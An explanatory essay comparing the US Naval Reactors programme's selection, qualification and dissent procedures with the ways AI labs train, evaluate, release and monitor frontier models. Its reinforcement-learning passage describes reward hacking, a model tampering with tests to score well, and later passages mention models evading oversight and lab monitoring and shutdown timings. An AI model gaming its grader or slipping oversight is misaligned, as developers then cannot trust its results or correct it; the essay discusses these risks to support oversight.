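# Qualification and personal accountability for engineers who operate frontier AI systems

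## What qualification and personal accountability mean, and who operates a frontier model

In the United States Navy's nuclear programme, qualification is a formal finding that a named person may do a specified job on a reactor. The person must first prove competence through study, examinations and supervised work on a running plant. Personal accountability means that a named individual answers for a decision, even if others took part in it.

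Engineers at AI companies make decisions of comparable weight about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An engineer can start the computing job that creates such a model, change what the model learns or help release it to the public, mostly under rules the employer wrote. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in 2026 that the leading laboratories largely make their own rules for these risks. Should these engineers have to qualify first, as reactor operators do?

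### The naval programme and its legal basis

The naval programme began as one small office. In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and several colleagues to the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee to learn reactor technology, and on 4 August 1948 it created a Nuclear Power Branch under Rickover, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). Rickover also obtained a post in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled nuclear technology, which let him tell each body that the other wanted the work done, as Charles Yang recounts in *Rickover's Lessons*. The submarine Nautilus was ready for its first sea trials on 17 January 1955, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Nuclear Navy* (1974). Rickover stayed until 1982, and in February of that year an executive order formalised the arrangement he had built. Congress has kept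 the order in force, and its text now accompanies the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). One director, with an eight-year term, heads both the Navy's and the Energy Department's halves of the programme, together called Naval Reactors. The order makes the director responsible for every naval reactor from research to disposal. It also gives the director charge of training and a say in the selection, qualification and assignment of the people who supervise, operate or maintain the plants.

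Rickover held that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual", words that the Department of Energy still prints. That person may share it or delegate it and still carry all of it. By his test, if nobody can point to the responsible person after something goes wrong, there never was one. It is harder to say how much of the programme's record comes from this rule. Hewlett and Duncan, historians at the Atomic Energy Commission, began their book partly to find out whether Rickover had a formula that others could use, and they remarked that he and his staff had been unable to define it. Anyone who copies the programme has to guess which parts account for its record.

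### Four kinds of permission

"Licensing" AI work can mean any of four arrangements, which differ in who can revoke the permission and what the person or company must then stop doing.

| Permission | Who grants it | Who can withdraw it | What withdrawal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal qualification | The employer | The employer | Doing that job for that employer |
| Professional certificate | A professional body, usually after an examination | The same body | Using the title; the work stays legal unless some other rule demands the certificate |
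| Individual licence | A government agency, or a board with legal powers | The same authority | Doing that kind of work for anyone in the jurisdiction |
| Company licence | A government regulator | The regulator | Building, running or releasing the product, whoever the company employs |

Civil nuclear power in the United States uses two of these at once. The utility holds a licence for the plant from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and each control-room operator holds a personal licence from the same agency. In medicine, a certificate may matter little by itself. An American doctor who loses a state licence has to stop practising, but one who loses only a specialty board's certificate can continue, though some hospitals will refuse to take them on.

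The naval programme relies on internal qualification. The U.S. Navy's *BUPERSINST 1540.41E* (2017), a personnel instruction, makes the Chief of Naval Personnel responsible for ensuring that people sent to supervise, operate or maintain a naval reactor plant are fully qualified, and it calls for Naval Reactors to agree to their selection and assignment. No outside agency licenses the Energy Department's side of the programme. The U.S. Code's *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities* (2025) bars the use of federal funds for NRC licensing of the department's defence work. In Rickover's day, the NRC compared the civil and naval systems and observed that it only offered guidance on choosing civil operators, while Rickover interviewed the Navy's officer candidates himself.

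The naval qualification has nearly the force of a licence because one office, Naval Reactors, covers every naval reactor in the country. Someone it rejects cannot work on any of them. An AI company's internal qualification would lack that reach, since an engineer who lost it could join a competitor the following month. Naval Reactors is also part of the government and has no product to sell, whereas a company that examined its own engineers would be judging people whose work it needs finished.

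A company licence would partly address both problems. A regulator could stop a release by withholding the licence, but the licence alone would not determine which engineers may alter a model. The regulator would have to add staffing conditions, as the NRC does for civil reactors, or license engineers individually, as some have proposed.

### The stages of a model's life and the actions that change its risk

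No job at an AI company exactly matches a reactor operator's. According to the Department of Energy, naval crews run their reactors with no scientists or engineers on board, and the reactors are stable enough to handle changes in operation without an immediate response from the crew. Headquarters staff make all the major technical decisions. Two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, kept a similar division when they proposed a naval AI office modeled on Rickover's in *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* They wanted one leader accountable for the whole effort and sailors who knew enough theory to resist blind trust in algorithms, but those sailors would operate weapons that engineers had designed for them.

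Operating and engineering roles are less distinct at an AI company than in the navy. The engineer who launches a training run may also have written its code and chosen its targets. Such an engineer partly resembles both the sailor at the control panel and the headquarters engineer who approves a change to the plant.

Published accounts divide a model's life into a few stages, which are too broad for tracing what one person can do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) separates development, which includes designing the system, training it and adding safeguards, from deployment, which means giving it to some set of users or using it for real tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

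A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a training run is the computing job that sets them. In pretraining, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months while the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and the job adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Many people prepare a run, but one person with the right permissions can start it or change the data that goes in. The job also saves copies of the weights during the run, and anyone who can read that storage can copy the file. Whoever holds a copy can run or retrain the model outside the company's monitoring, and the company cannot recall it.

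**Reinforcement learning.** Next the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores each attempt. The training job shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. That score is the reward, so an engineer who edits the grader changes what the model learns. If the grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, a model that tampers with the tests will score as well as one that repairs the program. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for cases like this, where a model collects high reward without achieving the intended outcome. A colleague can read the few lines of code that contain a grader error, but the error's effects are much harder to find once training has carried them into the weights.

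OpenAI has begun to make individuals accountable for decisions at this stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risk. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), by the journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A second team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the safety case and the handling of any incident, and the company counts this in performance reviews. These guidelines, which OpenAI was still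 putting into practice when it published them, are rules of accountability. A qualification rule would also require the leader and the engineers to have first shown an examiner that they could recognise a faulty grader or a leaking test environment.

**Evaluation.** Testers then measure what the model can do and how it behaves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the model-testing nonprofit METR, compares company policies, which typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. A tester who tries only simple prompts, or who tests an early copy of the weights, can raise the risk by missing a dangerous ability and reporting that it is absent. Testers can also raise the risk directly, because many evaluations let the model run code, and the person who configures the test decides what the model could reach if it misbehaved.

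**Internal use.** Employees often work with a model before the public does, for instance to write code or run experiments. The main action to watch at this stage is giving the model access, such as a password, permission to change the company's own software or an exemption from monitoring. Very few people need to agree to this, and the model may then be working on the systems that will train its successor. Formal rules can also cover internal use less fully. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies its risk processes to models deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades human oversight.

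**Release.** Senior people decide whether to approve a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The form of release matters as much as the date. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access can withdraw the model later, but once it publishes the weights, it loses that option and most of its power to correct a mistake.

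Engineers can change a model after its release. They can fine-tune it, which means a further, usually smaller, training run that alters the weights. They can also edit the system prompt, the written instructions that the company places ahead of each conversation. The prompt is ordinary text, so one person can rewrite it in minutes without a training run if the company's controls allow it. The new instructions can reach every user of the product the same day. The edit is easy to reverse if somebody notices it.

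Halting a job can lower the risk at any of these stages, and OpenAI has published timings for it. Under the monitoring rules it described in August 2026, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes software, which the company had built by November, that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and also stops it if Control Room itself fails.

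These are the company's figures for its own systems. If they are accurate, the alert can take up to half an hour to go out. Staff then have up to another half an hour to judge whether strange behaviour is an attack, a fault or nothing, and the software stops the model about half a minute after somebody decides to stop it. Making that judgement is probably the closest thing in AI work to the job of a watchstander, the qualified sailor who fills an operating post during a shift and has practised the response to an emergency. OpenAI's August rules gave the decision to three teams, whereas a rule on the naval pattern would give it to one named person on duty.

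## How naval reactor operators are selected, trained and qualified

A college senior who wants to work on submarine reactors as an officer will train for about a year before joining a crew. A high school graduate who enlists for the same work as an electronics technician will train for about a year and a half. The U.S. Navy (2026) classes electronics technicians in its nuclear branch as reactor operators. Both recruits will then have to qualify again on the submarine itself.

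### Selection

The U.S. Navy's *Nuclear Propulsion Training (Surface and Submarine)* (2019) requires officer candidates to have a year of college calculus and a year of calculus-based physics. The application includes college transcripts, admission-test scores and a medical examination for radiation work. A board of officers reads it and decides whom to send to Washington for interviews. Students who apply through a recruiter also have a technical interview by telephone before the trip, according to Navy Recruiting Command's guide for applicants, *DC Interviews* (2016). The guide puts the number of places at 25 to 35 a month.

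In Washington, engineers at Naval Reactors question each candidate on mathematics and physics. In *Underway on Nuclear Power!*, Withington describes his interviews as a history major at the Naval Academy. His first interviewer asked him to express the velocity of a friend's plane in terms of the velocity of his own car, and the questions went on for an hour. After a second technical interview, he had about five minutes with the director, Admiral Kirkland Donald. Donald asked what Withington did as an adviser on the academy's honour code, how he would punish people who broke it, and why. He asked nothing technical. Soon afterwards, a commander welcomed Withington to the programme.

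Krahn explains in *Naval Reactors (NR)* that the interviewers work without set questions or formal criteria. They see the candidate's grades, and they look above all for intelligence, forcefulness and common sense. Krahn, a former Naval Reactors engineer, wrote to interest the rest of the Energy Department in its personnel methods. Some of his details may be out of date, since Westinghouse still ran the programme's Bettis laboratory when he wrote and another contractor runs it now. For example, he counts three technical interviews, while Recruiting Command's guide lists two for ships' officers and three for headquarters engineers.

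Recruiting Command advises candidates who get stuck on a problem to explain what they have tried and what they would do next. It also warns candidates not to blame a professor for a bad grade, because the programme expects people to answer for their own performance.

The director decides every officer's case personally. Candidates with marginal results may get an extra interview, and Recruiting Command estimated in 2016 that 75 to 80 per cent of them were eventually accepted. The director at the time had also accepted some candidates whom the interviewers had not recommended and rejected some whom they had recommended. The director is still personally involved. Rice Magazine's *From Classroom to Command* describes a student whose selection as a headquarters engineer ended with an interview with Admiral William Houston, the present director.

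This makes one named person responsible for every admission, as Rickover's idea of responsibility would require. It is less clear that interviewing candidates for a few minutes helps an admiral choose better ones. Research on hiring has generally found that unstructured interviews predict job performance less well than structured ones. Naval Reactors also cannot easily check its own judgement, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have done on a reactor.

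Enlisted technicians do not meet the director of Naval Reactors. Krahn writes that Rickover himself approved every sailor in the first crew of Nautilus, but that for later enlisted recruits Naval Reactors relied on stricter versions of the Navy's ordinary entry standards. The U.S. Navy's *Nuclear Ratings Overview* lists a high-school diploma, a year of algebra and high marks on the armed forces' entrance test as requirements. Recruits can qualify with a total above 252 on four parts of that test, such as arithmetic reasoning and electronics, or with a total above 235 and a good enough score on a separate Navy test.

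### Nuclear Power School

After basic training, the technician spends about 26 weeks at a preparatory school in South Carolina, which teaches mathematics and practical work on equipment. Machinist's mates, who will run the pumps, valves and turbines, spend about 13 weeks there. All of them then go to Nuclear Power School, which lasts 24 weeks according to the Department of Energy and 26 according to the Navy's page on the ratings.

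Enlisted students study thermodynamics, reactor principles and the basics of radiation at first-year college level. Officers, who already have degrees, study the same subjects at graduate level, along with electrical engineering and reactor dynamics (how a reactor's power changes over time).

Rickover wanted operators to know why they were taking an action as well as which action to take, and the department still gives this as the purpose of the training. For example, a leaking steam pipe draws off extra steam, which takes more heat out of the reactor's cooling water. The water returns to the reactor colder and denser, so it slows neutrons more effectively, and slower neutrons split more uranium. Reactor power therefore rises even though nobody has moved a control rod. An operator who understood the physics would consider a leak in the steam pipes as well as a fault in the reactor.

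Krahn adds a reason particular to submarines, which cannot call anyone while keeping radio silence. Normally, a crew can telephone Naval Reactors for technical help, even from Guam or Diego Garcia, and headquarters confirms any approval in writing within 24 hours. If the plant goes outside normal limits during radio silence, the people on board have to bring it back within them and work out what damage it may have suffered.

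### The prototype

Both recruits next spend 24 weeks learning to operate a working reactor, either on a moored training ship in Charleston, South Carolina, or at a land-based prototype in New York State. They attend more classes and stand watches under experienced instructors, and each must qualify on a watchstation there before going to sea. The U.S. Navy (2018) required each enlisted instructor to be qualified on the senior watchstation of his or her trade and to have Naval Reactors' approval.

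Simulators supplement the reactors. Krahn reports that Naval Reactors wanted trainees to work on a real plant because it behaves like the ship's plant and exposes them to the same risks. The U.S. Navy (2004) instructed commands to run interactive training equipment as formally as an actual reactor plant, because slack watchstanding in training could carry over to the real plant.

Technicians qualify on every watchstation in their trade. Officers must train on all the watchstations, including those that only enlisted sailors fill at sea, before qualifying as Engineering Officer of the Watch, who supervises the plant during a shift. An officer who has worked at the reactor panel knows roughly how long each action takes and which reading should move first, and so can tell when an operator's report makes no sense. Krahn describes the aim as making officers as competent in plant operation as the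 most senior enlisted specialists. That is a lot to learn in 24 weeks, and a new officer presumably knows each job less well than a sailor who does it every day.

Trainees must pass written examinations, oral examinations and assessments of their performance on the plant. For the steam leak, a written paper might ask how far power would rise after a given fall in water temperature. Everyone answers the same questions and the papers stay on file, but a trainee can pass by learning old answers. An oral examiner can then ask what would happen if a pump were also out of service, and continue until the trainee no longer understands, but the result depends more on the examiner than it does in a written examination.

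A drill tests whether trainees can use their knowledge in time. Instructors simulate a steam leak, and the trainee has to spot the pattern in the readings, report it and take the right steps in the right order while alarms sound and other people talk. But a drill covers only the fault the instructors chose, so handling a steam leak well is weak evidence that the trainee could handle an electrical fire.

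About a tenth of students failed academically when Krahn wrote. The director had to personally approve dropping any officer from the programme, which let him ask whether the person or the training was at fault.

### Qualifying again on the ship

When the two arrive on their submarine, neither can take a watch alone. According to the Department of Energy, newcomers must requalify completely on the new plant, even though they have just qualified on another. Ships of different classes have different equipment, and two ships of the same class may differ after years of repairs. A sailor who knew where to find a valve at the prototype may have to learn where it is on the submarine. The captain also must be able to trust people someone else trained.

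A newcomer works through a list of systems and tasks. For each item, a qualified member of the crew questions the newcomer and signs only if satisfied with the answers. If the newcomer later turns out not to know a system, the signature identifies who vouched for them. The newcomer also stands watches beside a qualified operator and finally faces an oral board.

The rules are stricter for supervisors. The U.S. Navy's *Changing or Removing Primary Navy Enlisted Classification Codes for Nuclear Propulsion Plant* (2009) normally required a supervisor to have six years of service, current qualification on specified watchstations and satisfactory marks in areas such as knowledge and quality of work. A supervisor who moved to another nuclear ship had six months to requalify. If the supervisor had not requalified by then, the captain had to recommend either a return to operator status or removal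 from nuclear work. The Navy's *Changing or Removing Navy Enlisted Classification Codes for Nuclear Propulsion Plant Personnel* (2021) has since replaced that instruction, so the current limits may differ.

The Navy records each sailor's nuclear status as a code in the personnel file. Under the 2009 rules, a sailor who left for non-nuclear work received a different code and could not return to a reactor until a central office had reviewed the record. The Navy could remove a sailor's nuclear codes for poor performance, lost proficiency or unreliability, but not for lack of motivation. It refused requests from sailors who wanted to give up the code, because it did not want to lose people it had spent so long training. Captains could not use removal as a substitute for discipline.

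### Standing a watch

On a typical submarine, the Engineering Officer of the Watch supervises a small control room where enlisted operators sit at panels for the reactor, the electrical system and the steam throttles. A senior enlisted supervisor moves through the engine room and checks the watchstanders there. Once qualified, the technician from Charleston may operate the reactor panel.

A watch begins with a turnover. The technician reads the logs and looks over the panel, and the operator on duty explains which equipment is out of service and what work is under way. The technician then formally takes the watch. Until then, the previous operator is responsible for the panel, so investigators can later determine who was responsible when an error occurred.

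Watchstanders record temperatures, pressures and other readings at set intervals and mark any that fall outside their limits. A series of readings can show a slow leak even when a single reading looks normal. Recording them also makes people look at instruments they might otherwise ignore. But a bored watchstander can copy down the previous hour's number, which is one reason supervisors go round and check.

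Written procedures govern most work on the plant. An operator who receives an order repeats it back before acting, so that the supervisor can catch a misunderstanding. If the procedure does not fit what operators see, they should stop and ask the supervisor, who may have to take the question to the captain or to headquarters. Operators memorize the first steps for some emergencies because they would have no time to look them up. Junior technicians also learn the tag-out procedure, in which someone attaches a warning tag to a valve or switch so that nobody moves it while a colleague is working on the equipment.

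Casualty drills continue throughout a sailor's time on board. A few crew members plan and simulate a fault, for instance by telling a watchstander that a gauge shows falling pressure. The watch team responds while observers stand near the real controls to prevent a mistake from causing damage. Afterwards the crew goes over what went wrong. A drill can also expose a poor procedure or a badly placed control, which an examination of one person would be unlikely to reveal.

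### Engineer officer and commanding officer

Every nuclear-trained officer must later qualify as an engineer officer, the head of a ship's engineering department, by passing a comprehensive examination that Naval Reactors headquarters administers. According to Krahn, it has written and oral parts. The officer's own ship gives the earlier examinations, and its captain may badly need another watchstander, so headquarters has less reason to be lenient.

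Officers who are about to command a nuclear-powered ship return to headquarters for a course that lasts three months, according to Krahn. Senior engineers there teach reactor physics, thermodynamics, chemistry, radiation shielding, metallurgy and welding, and the written and oral examinations go further than those for engineer officers. In an emergency, the captain, the second-in-command and the chief engineer have to make decisions immediately, and Krahn says the programme expects them to be the most technically qualified people on board.

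The director makes the final decision on each of these advanced qualifications. Officers have a limited time to reach each stage, though Krahn does not say how long. The programme makes what he calls intense efforts to help those who struggle, but an officer who still fails to qualify must leave the programme permanently. This is much harsher than most professional examinations, which candidates can usually retake. The rule protects ships from officers who would pass only after repeated attempts, but it probably also loses some who would have become competent with another year. It also gives an officer near the deadline a strong reason to hide any gap in knowledge.

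The director's career followed this route. According to the Department of Energy's *Admiral William J. Houston*, Houston served as a junior officer on one submarine, engineer officer on a second and second-in-command of a third, then returned to the second as captain.

Engineers at headquarters approve changes to reactors but do not operate them, so they qualify differently. The U.S. Navy's *Program Authorization 100B* (2025) requires candidates to have at least a B in calculus and physics, and only the director can waive the educational requirements. In Krahn's time, candidates took an introductory course and then a graduate programme at the Bettis laboratory, which ended with the design of a reactor core that could shut down safely even with one control rod stuck outside it. They then worked shifts at a prototype for three weeks and spent two weeks in a shipyard. They could not gain signature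 authority, which is permission to approve technical actions on headquarters' behalf, until later.

### The Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board

The Atlantic and Pacific Fleet commanders each have a Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board, made up of experienced nuclear-trained officers from outside the ship's crew. The board comes aboard, usually about once a year, to conduct the Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination. Krahn mentions that headquarters engineers sometimes take part, and that colleagues regarded the assignment as a sign of success.

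The examiners read the ship's logs and training records, set written tests and question watchstanders. They also watch the crew operate the plant and respond to drills, so they can check the records against what the crew knows and does. If a sailor recorded as qualified last month cannot explain a basic system, the problem lies with the ship's own examiners as well as the sailor. A crew that does badly enough may have to correct its faults and be examined again before it can operate normally.

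The boards are independent of the ship but not of the Navy. Houston served on the Atlantic board before he became director, so at least one examiner had passed through the same schools, interviews and command course as the officers he was examining. That background helps a board recognise poor work quickly, but it may also give the members the same blind spots as the crew. Crews also know that an examination is coming, since a U.S. Navy fleet maintenance manual lists a sample notice for use beforehand. The results therefore show how a crew performs after it has had time to prepare, which is probably better than how it performs on an ordinary night.

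### What the programme says about its own success

The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* credits the programme's safety record to personal responsibility, technical knowledge, rigorous training and auditing. Krahn gives most weight to selection and argues that training probably cannot make up for choosing the wrong person. Each explanation is plausible, but the programme introduced all of these practices together and applied them to inherently stable reactors. It has no fleet with the same reactors but less selective recruitment or shorter training, so their effects cannot be separated by comparison.

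Krahn's one piece of evidence about change over time suggests that systematic interviews improved selection. The early headquarters staff were poorly screened, the results were mixed, and Rickover let some people go before the interviews became systematic. But the organisation was new and its engineers were still learning the technology, so the later improvement may have had several causes.

Official accounts also describe the rules better than they show how people follow them. The Department of Energy counts more than 158,000 people who have trained and qualified as operators since the programme began. That figure does not measure how strict the examiners were, how often tired crews gave signatures too easily, or how much graduates still remembered two years later.

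## What outside reviewers found about responsibility and dissent at Naval Reactors

In August 2002, NASA and the Navy began to compare how they kept astronauts and submarine crews safe. A NASA team visited Naval Reactors, and NASA (2003) describes what the team learned about how the office assigns responsibility and handles disagreement. The exchange stopped after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew, and resumed in mid-April.

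The team listed five sessions at Naval Reactors: an introductory meeting in October 2002, a planning meeting in January, a training seminar in May and two classified discussions in June. The sessions were scheduled for about 25 hours in total. The team also drew on documents such as Rickover's 1979 testimony to Congress and an earlier review by congressional investigators.

Storm Kauffman, the head of Naval Reactors' safety section, signed the report alongside the NASA and Navy team leaders. Their signatures covered the description of the programme and the comparison with NASA, while the suggestions for NASA came from NASA's own team. Kauffman's involvement probably kept out factual errors, but it also gave the programme a say in how it was described. The list of events includes no visit to a ship and no survey of junior engineers. The report is therefore good evidence of what the procedures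 require, but weaker evidence of what happens when a junior engineer defies a section head.

The seminar was the team's only chance to watch the programme at work. For three hours, staff from Knolls, one of the programme's two design laboratories, discussed the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger and its lessons, including the need for managers to seek out minority opinions. It was the 143rd time Knolls had given the seminar, and more than 5,000 people in the programme had attended since 1996. The hosts told NASA that they had changed nothing for the visit.

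A second source is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Public Meeting* (2003), the transcript of a hearing that September. The board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, questioned Kauffman and the naval programme's deputy director, Thomas Beckett. The questioners were friendly, and several past and present board members and staff, including Krahn, had worked in the programme. Beckett was more cautious than his hosts and warned that the lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience.

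### One responsible person, many signatures

Rickover's rule that sharing responsibility does not reduce it matters most when many people approve the same decision. If five people approve a pump repair, each may feel about a fifth responsible and assume that somebody else checked the hard part. In Rickover's view, each is fully responsible for what he or she approved, even if they disclaim that responsibility or fail to notice they had it.

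In a set of slides titled *Technical Culture & Safety*, Naval Reactors engineer Mosquera (2004) wrote that the organisation must be able to point to the person responsible, and that everyone must feel responsible for the whole, not just their own piece. These demands can conflict, because an investigator who is told that everybody was responsible may struggle to identify a particular person.

Naval Reactors deals with this by making one engineer the author of each decision. That engineer and their section head remain responsible for the safety of the action, however many colleagues agree to it. Each colleague is responsible for having agreed, and the director is responsible for everything.

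NASA found that Naval Reactors expected engineers to treat their requirements and analyses as their own for the rest of their careers, so that they would not choose a repair that would last only until their next posting. The office also encouraged them to write "Why?" documents recording the reasons for technical decisions.

### How a change reaches the director

In 2003, headquarters had about 380 people. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director, Admiral Frank Bowman, and below them were group heads and then "cognizant" engineers, each of whom looked after a particular component or subject. Most technical changes began with one of these engineers and a letter from a laboratory.

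Suppose the seals in a coolant pump are wearing out early and a laboratory wants to try a different material. The steps in this invented example are the ones NASA's team recorded.

The laboratory's engineers write a recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept, so the laboratory has to form its own judgement. One of its chemists thinks the new material will shed particles into the coolant. The recommendation must include that objection and explain why the laboratory rejected it. If the objection concerns reactor safety, the staff must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager.

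At headquarters, the engineer responsible for the pump asks other sections for comments, consults senior colleagues and often goes back to the laboratory with questions. The engineer then decides whether to approve the seal, approve it with comments or reject it, and writes the reply.

The reply then circulates inside headquarters, which staff call "tissuing" the letter. By this stage it should be the engineer's best answer, not a rough draft. The engineer chooses who must concur, which means agree in writing, and who only receives a copy. For the seal, those who must concur might include the specialists in fluid systems, materials and reactor safety, and the project officer for the affected ships. Anyone on the copy list can ask for another specialist to be added, which makes it harder for an author to leave out a likely critic.

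The director gets a pink copy of the letter at the same time. If he questions the letter, it stays on hold until someone, usually the author and the section head, clears it with him.

Each specialist who concurs must be satisfied that the action is sound in his or her own discipline and suitable overall. A materials engineer therefore cannot approve the material while privately thinking the whole repair unwise. If she believes the seal will harden at operating temperature, she raises this with the author, and section heads may join in if the two cannot agree. If they still disagree, she writes a dissent, and the director discusses it and the proposed reply with the people involved. He can decide the matter himself or ask for more work, such as a longer test at high temperature.

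If the reply changes substantially during review, the author must return to the people who have already concurred or circulate it again with another pink copy. A change that affected how crews used the pump would also need agreement from a section that includes sailors on shore duty. Headquarters sometimes has a ship try a new procedure before issuing it to the rest. After these checks, the laboratory is still expected to object if it sees a technical mistake in the reply.

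Nobody may take an official action by email, and engineers must write up any phone call in which they exchange official information. Rickover thought writing an argument down exposed weaknesses that people missed when they talked.

A staff member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board asked why so much central control did not create a huge bottleneck. Kauffman replied that some questions could wait and that headquarters could impose a safe temporary measure for urgent ones while it studied the problem. Earlier that year, engineers had spent about 36 hours evaluating a suspect circuit. They restricted how crews could operate the plant, then worked overtime on a permanent repair so they could lift the restriction.

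Beckett added that headquarters rarely allowed waivers (exceptions to a requirement). If a requirement turned out to be too narrow, headquarters usually broadened it instead. All the affected sections have to review a new requirement, and afterwards crews have one rule to follow, with no list of exceptions. A critic could say that broadening a requirement relaxes it for every ship, whereas a waiver relaxes it for one.

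Someone on OpenAI's training team has to write a dissent report for every frontier run. That guarantees an objection, but the writer may come to treat the report as a formality. At Naval Reactors, a dissent comes from a specialist who disagrees. It is therefore more likely to be sincere, but the specialist has to be willing to hold up a colleague's work.

### Who may sign and who may stop work

A junior engineer may write the reply about the pump, but only someone with signature authority can approve the laboratory's proposal for Naval Reactors. The approval binds others, since it can change how crews operate their plants or what equipment they have. Krahn describes several levels of this authority. Before granting it, senior engineers review a junior engineer's work and test whether the engineer understands the principles behind an assignment and how a decision would affect the fleet. The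 first tour lasts two to five years and serves as a trial, and the office does not ask people to stay if they cannot do the job.

Krahn ranks signature authority as the second-highest qualification for a headquarters engineer, just below a post that reports directly to the director. Signature authority may be a more useful model for AI companies than the reactor operator's watchstation, because it covers approving changes to a system, which is where an engineer editing a training run can do the most harm.

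Headquarters also keeps its own staff where contractors do the work. In 2003, it had about 70 people at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. An engineer who wants to lead one of these field offices first works in the main headquarters divisions, then spends one or two years as an assistant at a field office, with coursework and examinations specific to the site. The current field representative must endorse the candidate. Because the posting is temporary and a successful representative can expect a senior job back at headquarters, he or she has less reason to please the contractor.

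At shipyards and training reactors, field staff watch work on any of the three daily shifts, usually without notice. At the laboratories, they write up a deficiency and the manager has a week to respond. They can also stop unsafe work. If a field representative orders a training reactor to shut down, it cannot restart until the director agrees, so somebody has to explain to him what went wrong and why the correction is adequate. Kauffman told the board that such orders were very infrequent. Sites usually stopped the work themselves first because they knew how serious it was for a representative to step in.

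### The director's term, the contractors' fees and the safety section

Rickover thought nobody could master a nuclear job in a normal naval posting of three or four years. He won extensions for his engineers, but Krahn says this ruined their chances of promotion, and many left the Navy to stay as civilians or left the programme. The director's eight-year term protects at least one post from that pressure. Bowman (2003) told Congress in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that the job needs continuity and high rank. A longer term also makes a director more likely to still be in office when a bad decision is discovered, although many ships outlast several directors.

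The programme tries to give its contractors no reason to hurry. According to NASA, the companies that ran the laboratories recovered their costs and received a fixed fee, with no bonuses. Beckett explained that the fee depended on the amount of work in the contract, so a company gained nothing by cutting corners. Its financial incentive was to have the contract renewed after five or ten years.

The prospect of renewal is still an incentive, and a company that wants it might prefer not to give its customer bad news. The fixed fee also does not cover the whole programme. Beckett acknowledged that shipbuilding contracts rewarded good performance on cost and schedule and penalised bad performance.

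The head of the safety section has no equipment or project to manage, and so has less reason to trade safety for cost. The section analyses possible accidents, keeps up with civil nuclear regulation and concurs in decisions that affect reactor safety, but it has no special veto. If it objects to the new pump seal, its objection goes through the same steps as the materials engineer's and may reach the director.

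The programme reasons that giving a safety office the final word would let other engineers think of safety as that office's job. In a set of slides, Mosquera makes a similar point, that safety should not reside mainly in an oversight group. NASA's team also noticed that each extra person with an independent veto reduces the project manager's authority, which makes it harder to hold the manager accountable. Any specialist at Naval Reactors can refuse to concur and force a discussion, so the safety section has the same power as the other specialists.

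All of this depends heavily on the director, who is responsible both for keeping ships at sea and for keeping their reactors safe. Beckett told the board that in the early 1950s the first naval prototype had so many safety interlocks (devices that block an unsafe action) that it could not run, so Rickover disabled some of them. A safety office with a veto might have kept the interlocks and left the reactor idle, but in another case it might stop a director who had misjudged a risk.

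Outside review of the director's technical judgement was narrow. The NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety reviewed new designs but not daily operations. NASA's team thought that the more independent reviewers were of a programme, the less they generally knew about it. But the team still suggested a stronger independent safety organisation for NASA, so it did not conclude that everyone should copy Naval Reactors' narrow outside review.

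### Event reports and the pyramid

Ships, laboratories and training reactors must report departures from normal operation, including unexpected behaviour by equipment or people. The site writes an event report that describes what happened, assigns it to one or more of four causes (procedures, material, personnel or design) and proposes how to prevent it from happening again. Headquarters engineers review the proposal, the director receives a copy, and other sites read the report so they can check for the same fault.

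The site holds a critique before anyone settles on a cause, gathering the people involved as soon as possible to establish what happened. NASA's team described the emphasis as "wholly on fact finding, not on assigning blame". For the most serious events, senior managers usually hold a separate meeting afterwards on the underlying causes and long-term corrections. Separating the two discussions lets a technician who has just opened the wrong valve describe which label he read without also having to defend himself.

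The programme ranks problems in a three-level pyramid, adapted from H. W. Heinrich's work on industrial accidents, with a reactor accident at its tip.

| Level | Name | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| First order | Incident | The ship's captain or the head of the facility writes directly to the director |
| Second order | Near miss | Managers formally review it, and headquarters joins in some cases |
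| Third order | Deficiency | The site corrects it, usually without headquarters |

Staff at the site also critique many events too small for a formal report to headquarters, and outside examiners later read those critiques to judge whether the crew is honest about its faults. Future captains hear one lecture on megacuries, very large amounts of radioactivity, and another on picocuries, which are a million million million times smaller. The lesson is that a crew that takes care with the tiny amounts will not have to deal with the very large ones.

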